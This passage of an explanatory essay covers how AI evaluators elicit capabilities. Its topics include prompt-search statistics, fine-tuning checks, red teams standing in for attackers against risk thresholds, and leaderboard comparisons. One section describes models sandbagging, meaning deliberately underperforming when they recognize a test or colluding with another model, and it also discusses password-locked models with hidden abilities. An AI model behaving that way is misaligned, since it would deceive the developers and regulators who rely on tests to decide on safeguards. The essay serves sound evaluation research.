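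McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations scored against criteria that doctors wrote. All six stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points on average. But the share of attempts that passed a fixed mark was about 14 points higher when the researchers counted each attempt's best answer instead of its first, and most of that gain came within three submissions. An evaluator who allowed one submission and varied only the token limit could have drawn a flat curve well below what the same models reached with more submissions.

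The researchers similarly attribute the weak growth in their results to the protocol. They also describe their methods as a lower bound on what simple techniques can elicit, since they did not tailor the pipeline to each benchmark. When scores plateau, it is therefore better to try a different kind of change than to run the same search for longer. An evaluator could add worked examples, then a tool, then several attempts with a rule for choosing between them, and check whether any of these changes the score.

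### The best prompt for each question

The HealthBench gain has a complication, because it credits the model with its best answer to each question after the grading. Researchers sometimes treat prompts the same way. They run ten prompts and count a question as solved if any of the ten produced the right answer. This is a different quantity from the score of the best single prompt:

best single prompt = max over p of (1/n) Σ sᵢ(p)

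per-item maximum = (1/n) Σ (max over p of sᵢ(p))

In the first formula one prompt has to answer all n questions, while in the second the winner can change from question to question. The per-item maximum is always at least as high, and guessing can account for much of the difference. On a question with four options, ten independent random guesses include the right answer with probability

1 − (3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 94%

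A program that guesses at random would therefore have a per-item maximum of about 94% over ten prompts. On 100 questions, its best single prompt would score only about 32%, even with selection bias.

Open-ended questions are less vulnerable, but not immune. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) cites a result for Pythia-160M, a very small model that solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems in one attempt. With 10,000 attempts at each problem, it got at least one right answer for 57% of them. Taken at face value, this suggests a large hidden ability.

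To test that reading, Yona and colleagues built a baseline that ignores the problem. It lists the k most common answers in the benchmark's training set, mostly small whole numbers and simple fractions, and counts a problem as solved if the right answer is on the list. This baseline beat every Pythia model. The researchers also read ten correctly answered solutions from Pythia-12B, the largest of these models, and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine.

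Stronger models did better than the list, but guessing still explained part of their score. For Llama-3-70B with 1,000 attempts, the per-item maximum was 97%, compared with 73% for the list. Ten answers from the model followed by the 990 most common answers reached 91%. The paper proposes reporting the share of the remaining problems that the model adds:

(model's coverage − list's coverage) / (1 − list's coverage)

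For Llama-3-70B this is 24/27, or about 89%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the list never repeats an answer, while a model often repeats one many times. It also covers only 128 problems from each of two benchmarks with short answers. No list of common answers will contain a working program of several hundred lines, so a per-item maximum on programming tasks is much better evidence of ability, provided the tests can identify a correct program.

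A per-item maximum also isn't the score of any single prompt, so the lower-bound argument doesn't cover it. Achieving that score in practice requires a way to pick the right answer without seeing the answer key. This is easy in capture-the-flag tasks, where finding the string confirms success. In other tasks, the selection method makes mistakes, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that extra attempts can't remove them.

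Suppose each attempt at a question is right with probability a, and a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts wrong ones with probability f. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the accepted answer is right with probability

a / (a + (1 − a)f)

With a = 0.2 and f = 0.1, this is 71%, and the number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. A checker that accepts only one wrong answer in a hundred raises it to 96%. The per-item maximum for the same question approaches 100% as the number of attempts increases.

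If an evaluator includes the picking rule in the pipeline and scores its choices, the result is a valid lower bound under rules that allow several attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found in a small pilot that a language model choosing among the submitted answers recovered much of the gap on some benchmarks.

### Comparing prompting with further training

An evaluator can't tell from a prompt search what the search missed, and so needs a stronger method to check it against. The usual one is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task, so that its parameters change as well as its instructions.

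Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this to 61 open models on 24 benchmarks. Before testing each model on a benchmark, they fine-tuned it on that benchmark's training examples, using up to 50,000. They were concerned that some models had seen much more material resembling the tests than others, so that an ordinary test partly measures preparation.

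Fine-tuning made the benchmarks agree much more about which models were best. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after.

Emergent abilities seem to be absent in small models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that most of these sudden jumps disappeared once they fine-tuned every model on the same task data. The small models' near-zero scores were poor evidence of what those models could do after fine-tuning.

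These studies compared fine-tuned models with models given a plain question, so they don't show how much of the difference a good prompt search would have recovered. The larger study also used only small models, with no more than 14 billion parameters, and bigger ones may need less preparation.

A further difficulty is that fine-tuning can teach a model something it didn't know. If a score rises from 60% to 80% after training on 50,000 examples, the prompts could have failed to bring out an existing ability, or the training could have created one. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers some evidence for the first explanation. It obtained a similar improvement in agreement between benchmarks without a supervised training set, by training on one example and then on the test questions. One example can't teach much mathematics, but training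 on the same questions used for scoring weakens this evidence.

For an evaluator, a small training set is more informative than a large one. If fine-tuning on 50 examples beats the best prompt by 15 points on held-out items, the prompt search probably missed something. No gain is mild evidence that the search did well, but fine-tuning can fail too. Zhang and colleagues left six benchmarks out of their study because of problems such as training that failed to improve more than a fifth of the models.

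A more direct check uses models with a known hidden ability. Researchers can train a model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password, then give the model to evaluators who don't know the password and measure how much of the ability they recover. In some of these experiments, prompting recovered less of the ability than further training did.

A password-locked model also shows how far a lower bound can be from the maximum. One short string restores the model's full ability, so the best-case score over all prompts is high. But there are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lowercase letters, and nothing would lead an optimizer that rewrites instructions to try any of them. Its best score would stop improving early, at the level of the bad answers the model was trained to give without the password. Developers don't normally train models this way, and an ordinary model's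 unused abilities may be easier to reach, so unlocking such a model is probably harder than what most searches need to do.

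## Choosing the score for a risk threshold

A developer with a new model may have to judge whether it can do something dangerous enough to require safeguards, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A regulator reviewing the developer's evidence has to make the same judgement. Several developers therefore describe the dangerous abilities in advance, as capability thresholds, and state what they will do when a model reaches one.

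OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it covers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The company must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats.

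No benchmark measures that ability directly. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would indicate that a model may have reached the threshold. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or testing by experts, can then confirm or correct the result. A score of 50% on questions about failed experiments only roughly indicates whether a model can help a real novice, as the eight-week laboratory trial showed. Someone still has to decide which of the model's many possible scores to compare with the 50%.

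### The two errors

An evaluator can miss a dangerous ability, so the developer releases the model without safeguards, or raise a false alarm, so the developer restricts a harmless model. The best policy depends on how bad each error would be.

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm worth $200 billion. The expected cost of a miss is then $200 million. Suppose also that needless safeguards would cost $20 million. If q is the probability that the model has the ability, safeguards are worth having when, in millions of dollars,

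q × 200 > (1 − q) × 20

This is true whenever q is above 20/220, or about 9%. The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. If needless safeguards cost $100 million, the cutoff is still only 33%. A developer should therefore often restrict a model even if it probably lacks the ability.

Weak elicitation pushes the result in the wrong direction, because it makes misses more likely. It can also leave the developer unable to justify releasing a safe model. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 20% probability that the model has the ability. If the ability is there, a thorough search will find it 90% of the time and a hasty one 40% of the time, and neither search ever finds an ability that isn't there. When the hasty search finds nothing, the probability falls to

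0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 13%

When the thorough search finds nothing, the risk falls to 2.4%. With a cutoff of 9%, the developer still has to apply safeguards after the hasty search but can justify doing without them after the thorough one.

False alarms still do harm. In August 2026 OpenAI began to monitor far more of the training and testing of its most capable models. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models, and stricter security in its research systems brought "great cost and delays". Unnecessary restrictions also keep a model that finds software flaws from customers who would use it to repair them.

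A developer has a reason to test less thoroughly because it pays for needless safeguards, while other people suffer most of the harm if its tests miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company's reasons included perverse incentives in the old policy related to reaching higher capability thresholds.

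### Standing in for the attacker

A threshold for misuse concerns what an attacker could get out of the model, which is the motivated-user performance described earlier, with the attacker as the user. Typical performance understates this because most people aren't trying to build a weapon, while best-case performance may overstate it because it includes prompts that no attacker would find.

The usual position is that evaluators should match or exceed what the relevant attacker could do. OpenAI says it does this by testing with the model's most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best harness available. It also adapts its effort to the access attackers will have, and would fine-tune the model if it planned to publish the weights (the model's numerical parameters), because anyone who has them can train the model further.

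This seems to conflict with the fact that a search gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, which can't show that the model falls short of a threshold. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* resolves the conflict by changing whose performance the evaluator is trying to bound. A red team, which is a group of testers who play the part of attackers, tries to get the dangerous result. If the red team is at least as capable as the people it stands in for, then

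M(attacker) ≤ M(red team) ≤ best case

Here M is motivated-user performance, as before. The second inequality is the familiar lower bound on the model's best performance, and the first makes the red team's score an upper bound on M. The score can therefore underestimate the model's best performance and still be at least as high as a weaker attacker's. If the red team averages 30%, the best case might be 90%, but a weaker attacker shouldn't expect more than 30%.

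Redwood Research calls this human-bounding elicitation and gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. There are probably fewer than 100 lone-wolf terrorists, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled than a terrorist.

Comparing the red team with all the attackers together matters because one of them may get lucky. Suppose 50 attackers search separately, and the true accuracies of their final prompts have a standard deviation of 3 points. The luckiest attacker's prompt will be nearly 7 points better than the average. A red team that matches a typical attacker therefore hasn't matched the best of the 50.

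#### What has to be true

The red team needs to be at least as skilled as the attacker, both in the subject and in prompting. A microbiologist will notice that a reply about growing cells has left out a step and ask for it, while a software engineer may accept the reply as complete.

Elicitation also needs as much time as an attacker would have. An attacker who starts on the day of release can keep going for as long as the model is available. Anthropic (2026) reports in a log of policy changes that it once finished a round of tests three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. The company then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

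Evaluators spread their money over many tasks, so they can have a larger total budget than an attacker and still spend less on each task. A laboratory that spends $100,000 on 200 tasks has $500 for each, but an attacker with $10,000 and a single target can spend 20 times that amount on it. The red team should therefore match the attacker's budget per task, at least on the tasks that most resemble a real attack.

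A hacker can also keep trying until an attempt works, so the score has to come from a red team that had the same number of attempts and the same feedback as the hacker would.

The last assumption is that no better method appears later. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably can't build a red team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. But the red team can use the same published methods as the terrorists, so the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond if the results get worse. This only works while the developer controls the model. Once the weights are public or stolen, a worrying result comes too late for the developer to respond.

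#### Which attacker

The appropriate red team depends on the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes between people with something like an undergraduate science degree, who might make a known weapon, and a well-resourced team that might develop a new one. A footnote says such a team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programs. The last column of the table is an inference from the developers' descriptions of the attackers.

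| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the search should at least match |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | A novice with a basic technical background | Plain requests, ordinary tools and a long period of trying |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Prompts written by specialists, custom tools and a large budget |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Nobody, or someone who sets only a broad goal | The best harness and token budget anyone could give the model |

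In the last row, the model has to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. A person's skill at conversation hardly matters for these tasks, so the search should focus on the pipeline, especially the tools and how the model manages its memory over long tasks.

The red team may also lack knowledge that some attackers have. OpenAI no longer sets thresholds for nuclear weapons, partly because so much of the expertise is classified that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting.

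#### When the model holds back

Even if evaluators match the attacker's skill, the model may perform worse in the test than in use. It may refuse harmful tasks, which is why evaluators use versions with the refusals trained out. It may also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test to seem safe. The danger is a model that sandbags only when it recognizes a test, because an attacker has little to gain from one that sandbags for everybody.

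Redwood Research suggests fine-tuning the model on similar dangerous tasks, so that training penalizes any underperformance, but explains that this can fail. For example, a developer might have ten dangerous tasks, train on five and test on the other five. If the model holds back on only one strategically important task, such as colluding with another model, and that task is in the test half, training never corrects the behavior. Training on human demonstrations can also fail, because a model may do better with its own methods. On one benchmark of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, so teaching the agents to imitate people could have made them worse.

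In its post, Redwood judged that the models of the time couldn't sandbag in a well-targeted way. A developer has to judge this again for every new model, and Anthropic warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If a developer can't find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging, OpenAI proposes comparing the threshold with a conservative upper estimate of what the model would score if it weren't sandbagging.

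### Deciding when to stop

A critic of attacker-matching can object that it gives no clear stopping point. Evaluators rarely know how skilled the attackers are, and a cautious red team can always argue for more time and money. Trying to outdo every conceivable attacker may also be wasteful. If a threshold concerns novices, a dangerous result that 20 PhDs can extract after a year of work is weak evidence that novices could extract it too. A developer who restricts the model on that basis may be doing so unnecessarily.

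A search has no natural end, as the objection says, but a developer can choose a reasonable stopping point in advance. Evaluators can stop once a prompt crosses the threshold on enough held-out items, because one working prompt shows that the model can reach it. Otherwise, they can stop once they have spent a fixed multiple of the attacker's likely budget and the score is still below the threshold by a stated margin. Writing both rules down before testing makes it harder for a developer to stop as soon as the results look convenient.

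Evaluators can then give the test to a second team to check whether they stopped too early. If that team gains 10 points in a week, the first team's score was a poor guide to what an attacker would get. If it gains nothing, the first team's score is more credible, though two teams from the same company may share habits and overlook the same methods.

Comparing the red team with outsiders is a tougher check. Anthropic plans to improve its red team until it is better at finding ways around the company's safeguards than the combined participants in its bug bounty programs, which pay members of the public to report weaknesses. The plan concerns safeguards, not scores on dangerous tasks, but the same comparison would work for elicitation. If members of the public keep finding better prompts than the red team, the red team's results don't yet represent what the public can elicit.

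None of these checks is convincing for attackers backed by a powerful government. A developer can't show that its red team is better than an intelligence agency whose methods it has never seen. A low test score is therefore unlikely to rule out much of what these attackers could get the model to do, so the developer has to rely more on security and on controlling access to the model.

### What developers have committed to

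The commitments of OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly in how much they specify about elicitation. OpenAI's standard for its tests is what an attacker could elicit, and it treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what might emerge in real use. It commits to following new elicitation methods and reassessing its tests as needed. Whether a model has reached a threshold is still a matter of judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can conclude that it has, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for more research. The company's leaders make the final decision.

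OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy California's AI law and the European Union's Code of Practice, repeats the lower-bound principle. It adds that the company uses safety margins and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence that it was, because the company couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI did this with Astra in 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, said that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools. After more tests, *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, concluded that the model did meet the threshold. The early caution turned out to be justified, although a single case can't show how often such caution is needless. A rule that required proof of danger would have left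 Astra with weaker controls for more than three weeks, while the company had not shown that the model was either safe or dangerous.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective July 8, 2026, the company says it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry instead call for developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe. An earlier version of the policy let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

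Anthropic's experience helps explain the change. In February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research. But it acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it also published a report on the model's risk of sabotage.

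Asking for an argument lets evaluators use whatever method suits a new model, which is sensible when methods change every few months. But experts can disagree about whether an argument is strong, so readers of Anthropic's arguments should look for the facts that OpenAI's standard would require, such as which attacker the testers imitated and what budget they had.

A written commitment also doesn't guarantee good elicitation. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, either prompting the model to reason step by step or generating several answers and keeping the best. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low and began to track such gaps. It was right to disclose the omissions, since outsiders would have had trouble discovering them. A short checklist can prevent omissions of this sort.

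*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median total was 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds, the median was 17%, and a company that adopted the industry's best practices would have scored only 39%. The criteria are demanding, and the review, which came before Anthropic's rewrite, measured companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. It is still good evidence that outsiders could not have predicted from these documents how a company would treat a borderline score.

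Such documents now have some legal weight. As Stelling and colleagues explain, companies that sign the European Code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies an incentive to make vague commitments, because a promise to "use appropriate elicitation" is much harder to break than a promise to spend $500 per task.

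OpenAI is also changing its rules. In August 2026, it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described work on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. By November, OpenAI required one safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

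Elicitation is harder in reviews during development. Testers have less time with an unfinished model, and a prompt optimized one week may work poorly on the next week's version. The relevant attackers also differ. Nobody outside the company can use the model yet, so they are employees, thieves and the model itself.

### Leaving room for later improvements

A model that passes its tests in January may be used with much better prompts and tools by June. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A developer with a threshold of 50% and a margin of 10 points would act when the score reached 40%.

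The best-known basis for the size of such a margin is research cited by the AI Security Institute, in which techniques applied after training improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. An evaluator has to convert that increase into points on the test in question. If earlier models gained 2 points with each doubling of training compute, the margin would be about 5 points for a fivefold increase (2.3 doublings) and about 9 points for a twentyfold increase (4.3 doublings).

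That conversion is rough because the older estimate may not apply to models that already reason at length and use tools, and because scores don't always rise smoothly with compute. It also counts some improvements twice if evaluators have already used the same techniques. A test with a plain prompt needs the full margin, but if the test already includes tools, repeated attempts and an optimized prompt, the margin only has to cover later improvements.

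Developers have found margins hard to establish. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold buffer for further scaling. Anthropic later acknowledged that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions, and thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. That was a reasonable view at the time, but it is least reliable when an ability improves suddenly, which is when a margin is most needed.

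Repeating the tests reduces the margin a developer needs, as long as the developer can still restrict the model. With tests every six months, the margin has to cover six months of progress in elicitation. A developer that publishes the weights can't restrict the model later, so its margin has to cover every improvement for as long as anyone uses the model.

The evaluator should take a held-out score and add an explicit margin for future improvements in attackers' methods. The winning score on the tuning items is not a good substitute, even though selection bias makes it too high, because the size of that bias is unrelated to how fast those methods will improve.

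### A score of 44% against a threshold of 50%

Suppose a developer sets a risk threshold of 50% on tasks that involve breaking into computer systems. With the default prompt, the model scores 31%. An optimizer then finds a prompt that scores 44% on 200 held-out tasks, with a 95% interval from 37% to 51%. The last doubling of the search budget added 4 points.

The 31% score estimates what someone would get without looking for a better prompt. A serious attacker will look for one, so it is little reassurance that the score is 19 points below the threshold.

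The 44% is more relevant, but its interval includes 50%, so it doesn't rule the threshold out. The prompt that the search found might itself be good enough to reach the threshold. A developer could switch to a one-sided 95% limit, which is 49.8%, and declare the threshold ruled out, but a margin of 0.2 points is too small to justify releasing a dangerous model.

Testing on more tasks would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that an attacker may find a better prompt. If this prompt also scored 44% on 800 tasks, the interval would run from about 41% to 47%, which is convincing evidence that this prompt falls short of 50%. But if the curve keeps rising at the same rate, doubling the budget once more would raise the score to 48%, and doubling it again would raise it to 52%.

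The rate itself is uncertain, because four points on 200 tasks is a net gain of only eight successes. If a fifth of the results changed between the two prompts, the standard error of the gain is about 3 points, so the true gain from the last doubling could be anywhere from zero to 10 points. Repeating the whole search would give a better estimate.

The developer also needs a margin for later methods. Adding the 5 to 9 points from the example above raises the 44% to between 49% and 53%, before any allowance for sampling error.

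Reading the failures is one of the easiest ways to learn more. The model failed 112 of the 200 tasks, and 12 more successes would have brought it to 50%. Some failures may be easy to fix, such as those where a bug cut off the instructions, the model refused, or it submitted its work without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. The evaluators should fix such problems and run the tasks again, because an attacker would fix them in an afternoon. If the model misunderstood how the target system worked, and nothing the evaluators tried on the tuning tasks helped with that kind of error, the failure should still count.

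After all this, the developer might still be unable to show whether the model has reached the threshold. With a cutoff anywhere near 9%, it should apply the safeguards while it continues testing, as OpenAI did with Astra. It should also report only that it has not ruled out the threshold, because the evidence doesn't show that the model has reached 50%.

The same data can support a narrower conclusion about weaker attackers. Suppose the threshold concerned novices, and the evaluators are confident that no novice would manage even an eighth of their search budget. They saved the prompt that the search would have returned at that point, and it scores 32%, with an interval from about 26% to 38%. Adding 9 points for later methods raises the upper end to about 47%, so the evaluators can rule out the threshold for novices working on their own. But a novice could also copy the 44% prompt from a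 forum and benefit from the whole search.

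## Choosing the score for a product comparison

A buyer choosing between models needs the difference between their scores, which can mislead even if each score is accurate. Suppose two vendors sell equally good models and tune their prompts on 150 questions, but one vendor tries 500 prompts and the other tries 16. Under the assumptions of the earlier table on search budgets, the winning prompts will have true accuracies of about 73% and 68%. Accuracy on held-out questions will match both figures, and the buyer will see a lead of more than 5 points that comes entirely from the larger search.

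An evaluator can give every model the same prompt or the same search budget, or let each vendor use its own best setup. All three options sound fair, but they suit different buyers.

| Rule | What is equal | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt for every model | The wording and the pipeline | A buyer who will swap models under one prompt |
| Same search budget for every model | The effort spent on tuning | A firm that will tune before it deploys |
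| Each vendor's best setup | Only the test questions | A customer of the vendor's full product |

A travel website might send customers' questions to whichever model is cheapest that week, without rewriting the prompt at each switch. A model that needs special wording is a worse choice for this company. The designers of the HELM benchmarking framework chose plain, generic prompts for a similar reason. They wanted developers to build models that don't need "model-specific incantations", as Aali and colleagues recount. But a shared prompt can still favor one model, because whoever wrote it may have tested it on that model. Averaging over many prompts reduces this problem.

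A firm that plans to tune its prompts needs to know how well each model will perform after tuning, so each model should get the same search. But when models differ in price, a comparison can't equalize both the number of trials and the spending. If one model costs ten times as much per call, the same budget buys a tenth as many trials. Most firms are short of labelled cases, not computing, so it usually makes sense to give each model the same number of cases and trials and report the cost separately.

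Someone who subscribes to a coding assistant gets the vendor's tools and memory management along with the model, so a test without them would underestimate the product. But the vendor has to sell the setup it tested. In 2025 critics accused Meta of publishing scores for Llama 4 from an internal version of the model, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

### How prompts changed one leaderboard

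In their study of DSPy prompts, cited earlier, Aali and colleagues tested six models on three general benchmarks and four medical ones. They used five prompting methods: HELM's standard prompt, the same instruction in DSPy's layout, that layout with a request to reason step by step, and two optimizers.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Extra prompt tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 60.5 | 0 |
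| DSPy layout | 61.4 | 138 |
| DSPy layout with step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 164 |
| The two optimizers, averaged | 66.3 | 1,741 and 1,816 |

Almost all of the gain came from the step-by-step prompt, which anyone can type. Each optimizer run cost less than $10, but the worked examples it adds to the prompt cost money with every question. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, the optimized prompts would cost about $3,200 more than the step-by-step prompt over a million questions and score an average of a tenth of a point higher.

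The models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks when the researchers gave each model its best-performing prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of reasoning, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the standard prompt. With the best prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led by 80.6% to 78.4%.

The researchers chose the best prompts by their test scores, which introduces selection bias. With 1,000 questions, picking the highest score from five equally good methods would inflate it by about 1 point if the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Both models' scores are inflated this way, so much of the bias should cancel out in a comparison. Comparing the models under one method at a time avoids the bias.

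| Method | o3 Mini (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 77.1 | 76.3 | −0.8 |
| DSPy layout | 78.4 | 77.7 | −0.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 76.2 | 79.7 | 3.5 |
| Example selection | 76.5 | 80.1 | 3.6 |
| MIPROv2 | 76.1 | 80.6 | 4.5 |
| Best method for each model | 78.4 | 80.6 | 2.2 |

Claude leads under every method that includes step-by-step reasoning, and by more than it does when the best prompts are compared. So selecting the best prompts didn't create the reversal, and here it made the reversal look smaller. The reversal probably occurs because o3 Mini reasons before answering whatever the prompt, while the researchers ran Claude without a reasoning mode, so only o3 Mini was reasoning under the standard prompt.

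Overlap between two models' 95% intervals is a poor test of whether their scores differ, because both models answered the same questions. Many of the study's intervals overlap, including those for the two best scores on MMLU-Pro. If exactly one of the two models was right on 20% of the 1,000 questions, the difference between their scores would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points. Claude's 2.2-point lead would then be inconclusive, but the leads of 3.5 to 4.5 points would not. The paper uses a paired test of this kind to compare each prompting method with the standard prompt, pooling all the models and benchmarks. Its significant results are therefore evidence that the methods raise scores, not that one model is better than another.

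The evidence for the other changes in order varies in strength. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead, which is convincing evidence of a change. On MedCalc-Bench, where models calculate medical values from patient notes, o3 Mini led Claude by 13 points with the standard prompt and trailed it by 0.6 with the best ones. This is good evidence that o3 Mini lost its lead, but no evidence that Claude moved ahead.

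#### What the wrong ranking would cost a buyer

A changed ranking matters to a buyer only if it leads to a worse purchase. The ranking changed on five benchmarks, but the top model changed on only two, MMLU-Pro and MedCalc-Bench. A firm that bought the leader under the standard prompt and then optimized its prompt would have scored 2.2 points below the best choice on MMLU-Pro and 0.6 points below on MedCalc-Bench, and would have matched the best choice on the other five.

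On these benchmarks, at least, a buyer would lose more accuracy by choosing a model on tuned scores and then using the standard prompt than by choosing on default scores and then tuning. For medical calculations, a firm that chose by the tuned scores would have bought Claude, which got 21% right with the standard prompt, when o3 Mini would have got 34%.

Tuning the prompt could also change whether a small model is good enough. With the standard prompt, the open model Qwen3 4B trailed Llama 3.3 70B by 20 points on MMLU-Pro. With the best prompt for each, Qwen scored 68.6% and Llama 68.5%, though Qwen is about one eighteenth the size. A hospital that has to run a model on its own computers would care far more about this result than about the order of the top two models.

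The same prompt search may not help every model equally. MIPROv2 lowered Llama's score on MMLU-Pro from 64.7% to 56.5%, probably because it used only 35 questions to choose between prompts. A sensible firm would have checked the new prompt on other questions and gone back to the old one. An equal-budget comparison should therefore let every model keep its starting prompt if the search finds nothing better.

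The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and only o3 Mini reasoned by default. The best method raised its average score by 2.3 points, compared with about 6 points across all six. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so asking them to reason step by step would probably change today's rankings less.

### Tuning on company tasks

Public benchmarks may not resemble the work a firm wants done. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, added five datasets from the software company SAP to three public ones. The SAP tasks were to route requests to a digital assistant, answer questions from product documentation, advise customers about products, write database queries and extract details from delivery notes. (The study shares an author, Yifan Mai of Stanford, with the DSPy study.)

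The researchers tuned the instructions separately for five anonymized models from 2024. GPT-4o suggested changes after reading small batches of answers, and the program accepted a new instruction only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation cases. They compared the models' rankings before and after tuning with Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement that Zhang and colleagues used for benchmarks.

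The average τ over the eight datasets was 0.23. If ties are ignored, the two rankings agreed on about 62% of pairs of models, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. The routing task had a τ of 0.95, so tuning left the order almost unchanged. The customer-advice task had a τ of −0.40, so seven of the ten pairs reversed order.

The average probably overstates how much tuning matters. Five models form only ten pairs, and τ counts a swap between models 0.2 points apart the same as one between models 20 points apart. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, the rankings before and after tuning were almost unrelated (τ = −0.11). But Sadjoli and colleagues also report that tuning helped little there because the models were already very good at the task. When all the scores are close together near the top, changed answers to a few questions can reorder the whole ranking.

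The researchers ran each optimization only once and tested no reasoning models. Others cannot easily repeat the work because the names of the models are confidential. GPT-4o supplied the feedback for all five models, and its suggestions may have suited some better than others.

Some individual results are more useful to a buyer than the average. On the delivery notes, one model returned empty values until it was given a clearer instruction. The new instruction fixed only the format, but a customer would still benefit because SAP's software has to read the output. On GSM8K, an open 8-billion-parameter model ranked first after prompt optimization, both when the optimizer changed only the instructions and when it also chose worked examples. A firm that looked only at default scores might never have tried that model.

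### When only one developer tunes

Sadjoli and colleagues tuned every model, but a developer who publishes a comparison may have tuned only its own. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, simulated this with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. Many of these models accept a short instruction that describes the task. MTEB, the main public leaderboard for embedding models, scores each model with one instruction per task, which the model's developer can supply.

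The researchers tested six small open models on 11 tasks, using about 40 machine-written instructions per task. With the default instructions, bge-large ranked fifth. It rose to third when the researchers gave it the best instruction for each task and left the other models on their defaults. Giving a model's rivals their worst instructions could put any of the six first, including the one that ranked last by default. No developer controls its rivals' instructions on the leaderboard, so the researchers treat this last result as an upper bound on how far someone could manipulate the ranking.

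The rise to third place may be partly a correction, although the researchers describe it as a distortion. The default instructions for bge-large and its sister models were unusually bad on several tasks, so a fair search would also have raised those models' scores. But the researchers used the test scores to choose the best of about 40 instructions, so selection bias inflates the rise. Tuning all six models on questions separate from the test would show how much of the rise was deserved.

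Most of the models had published scores above their median score across the instructions in the study. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this needn't be intended to deceive, since a developer may simply report the score from the instruction that worked best during development. A buyer who writes a new instruction should still expect a somewhat lower score than the published one.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

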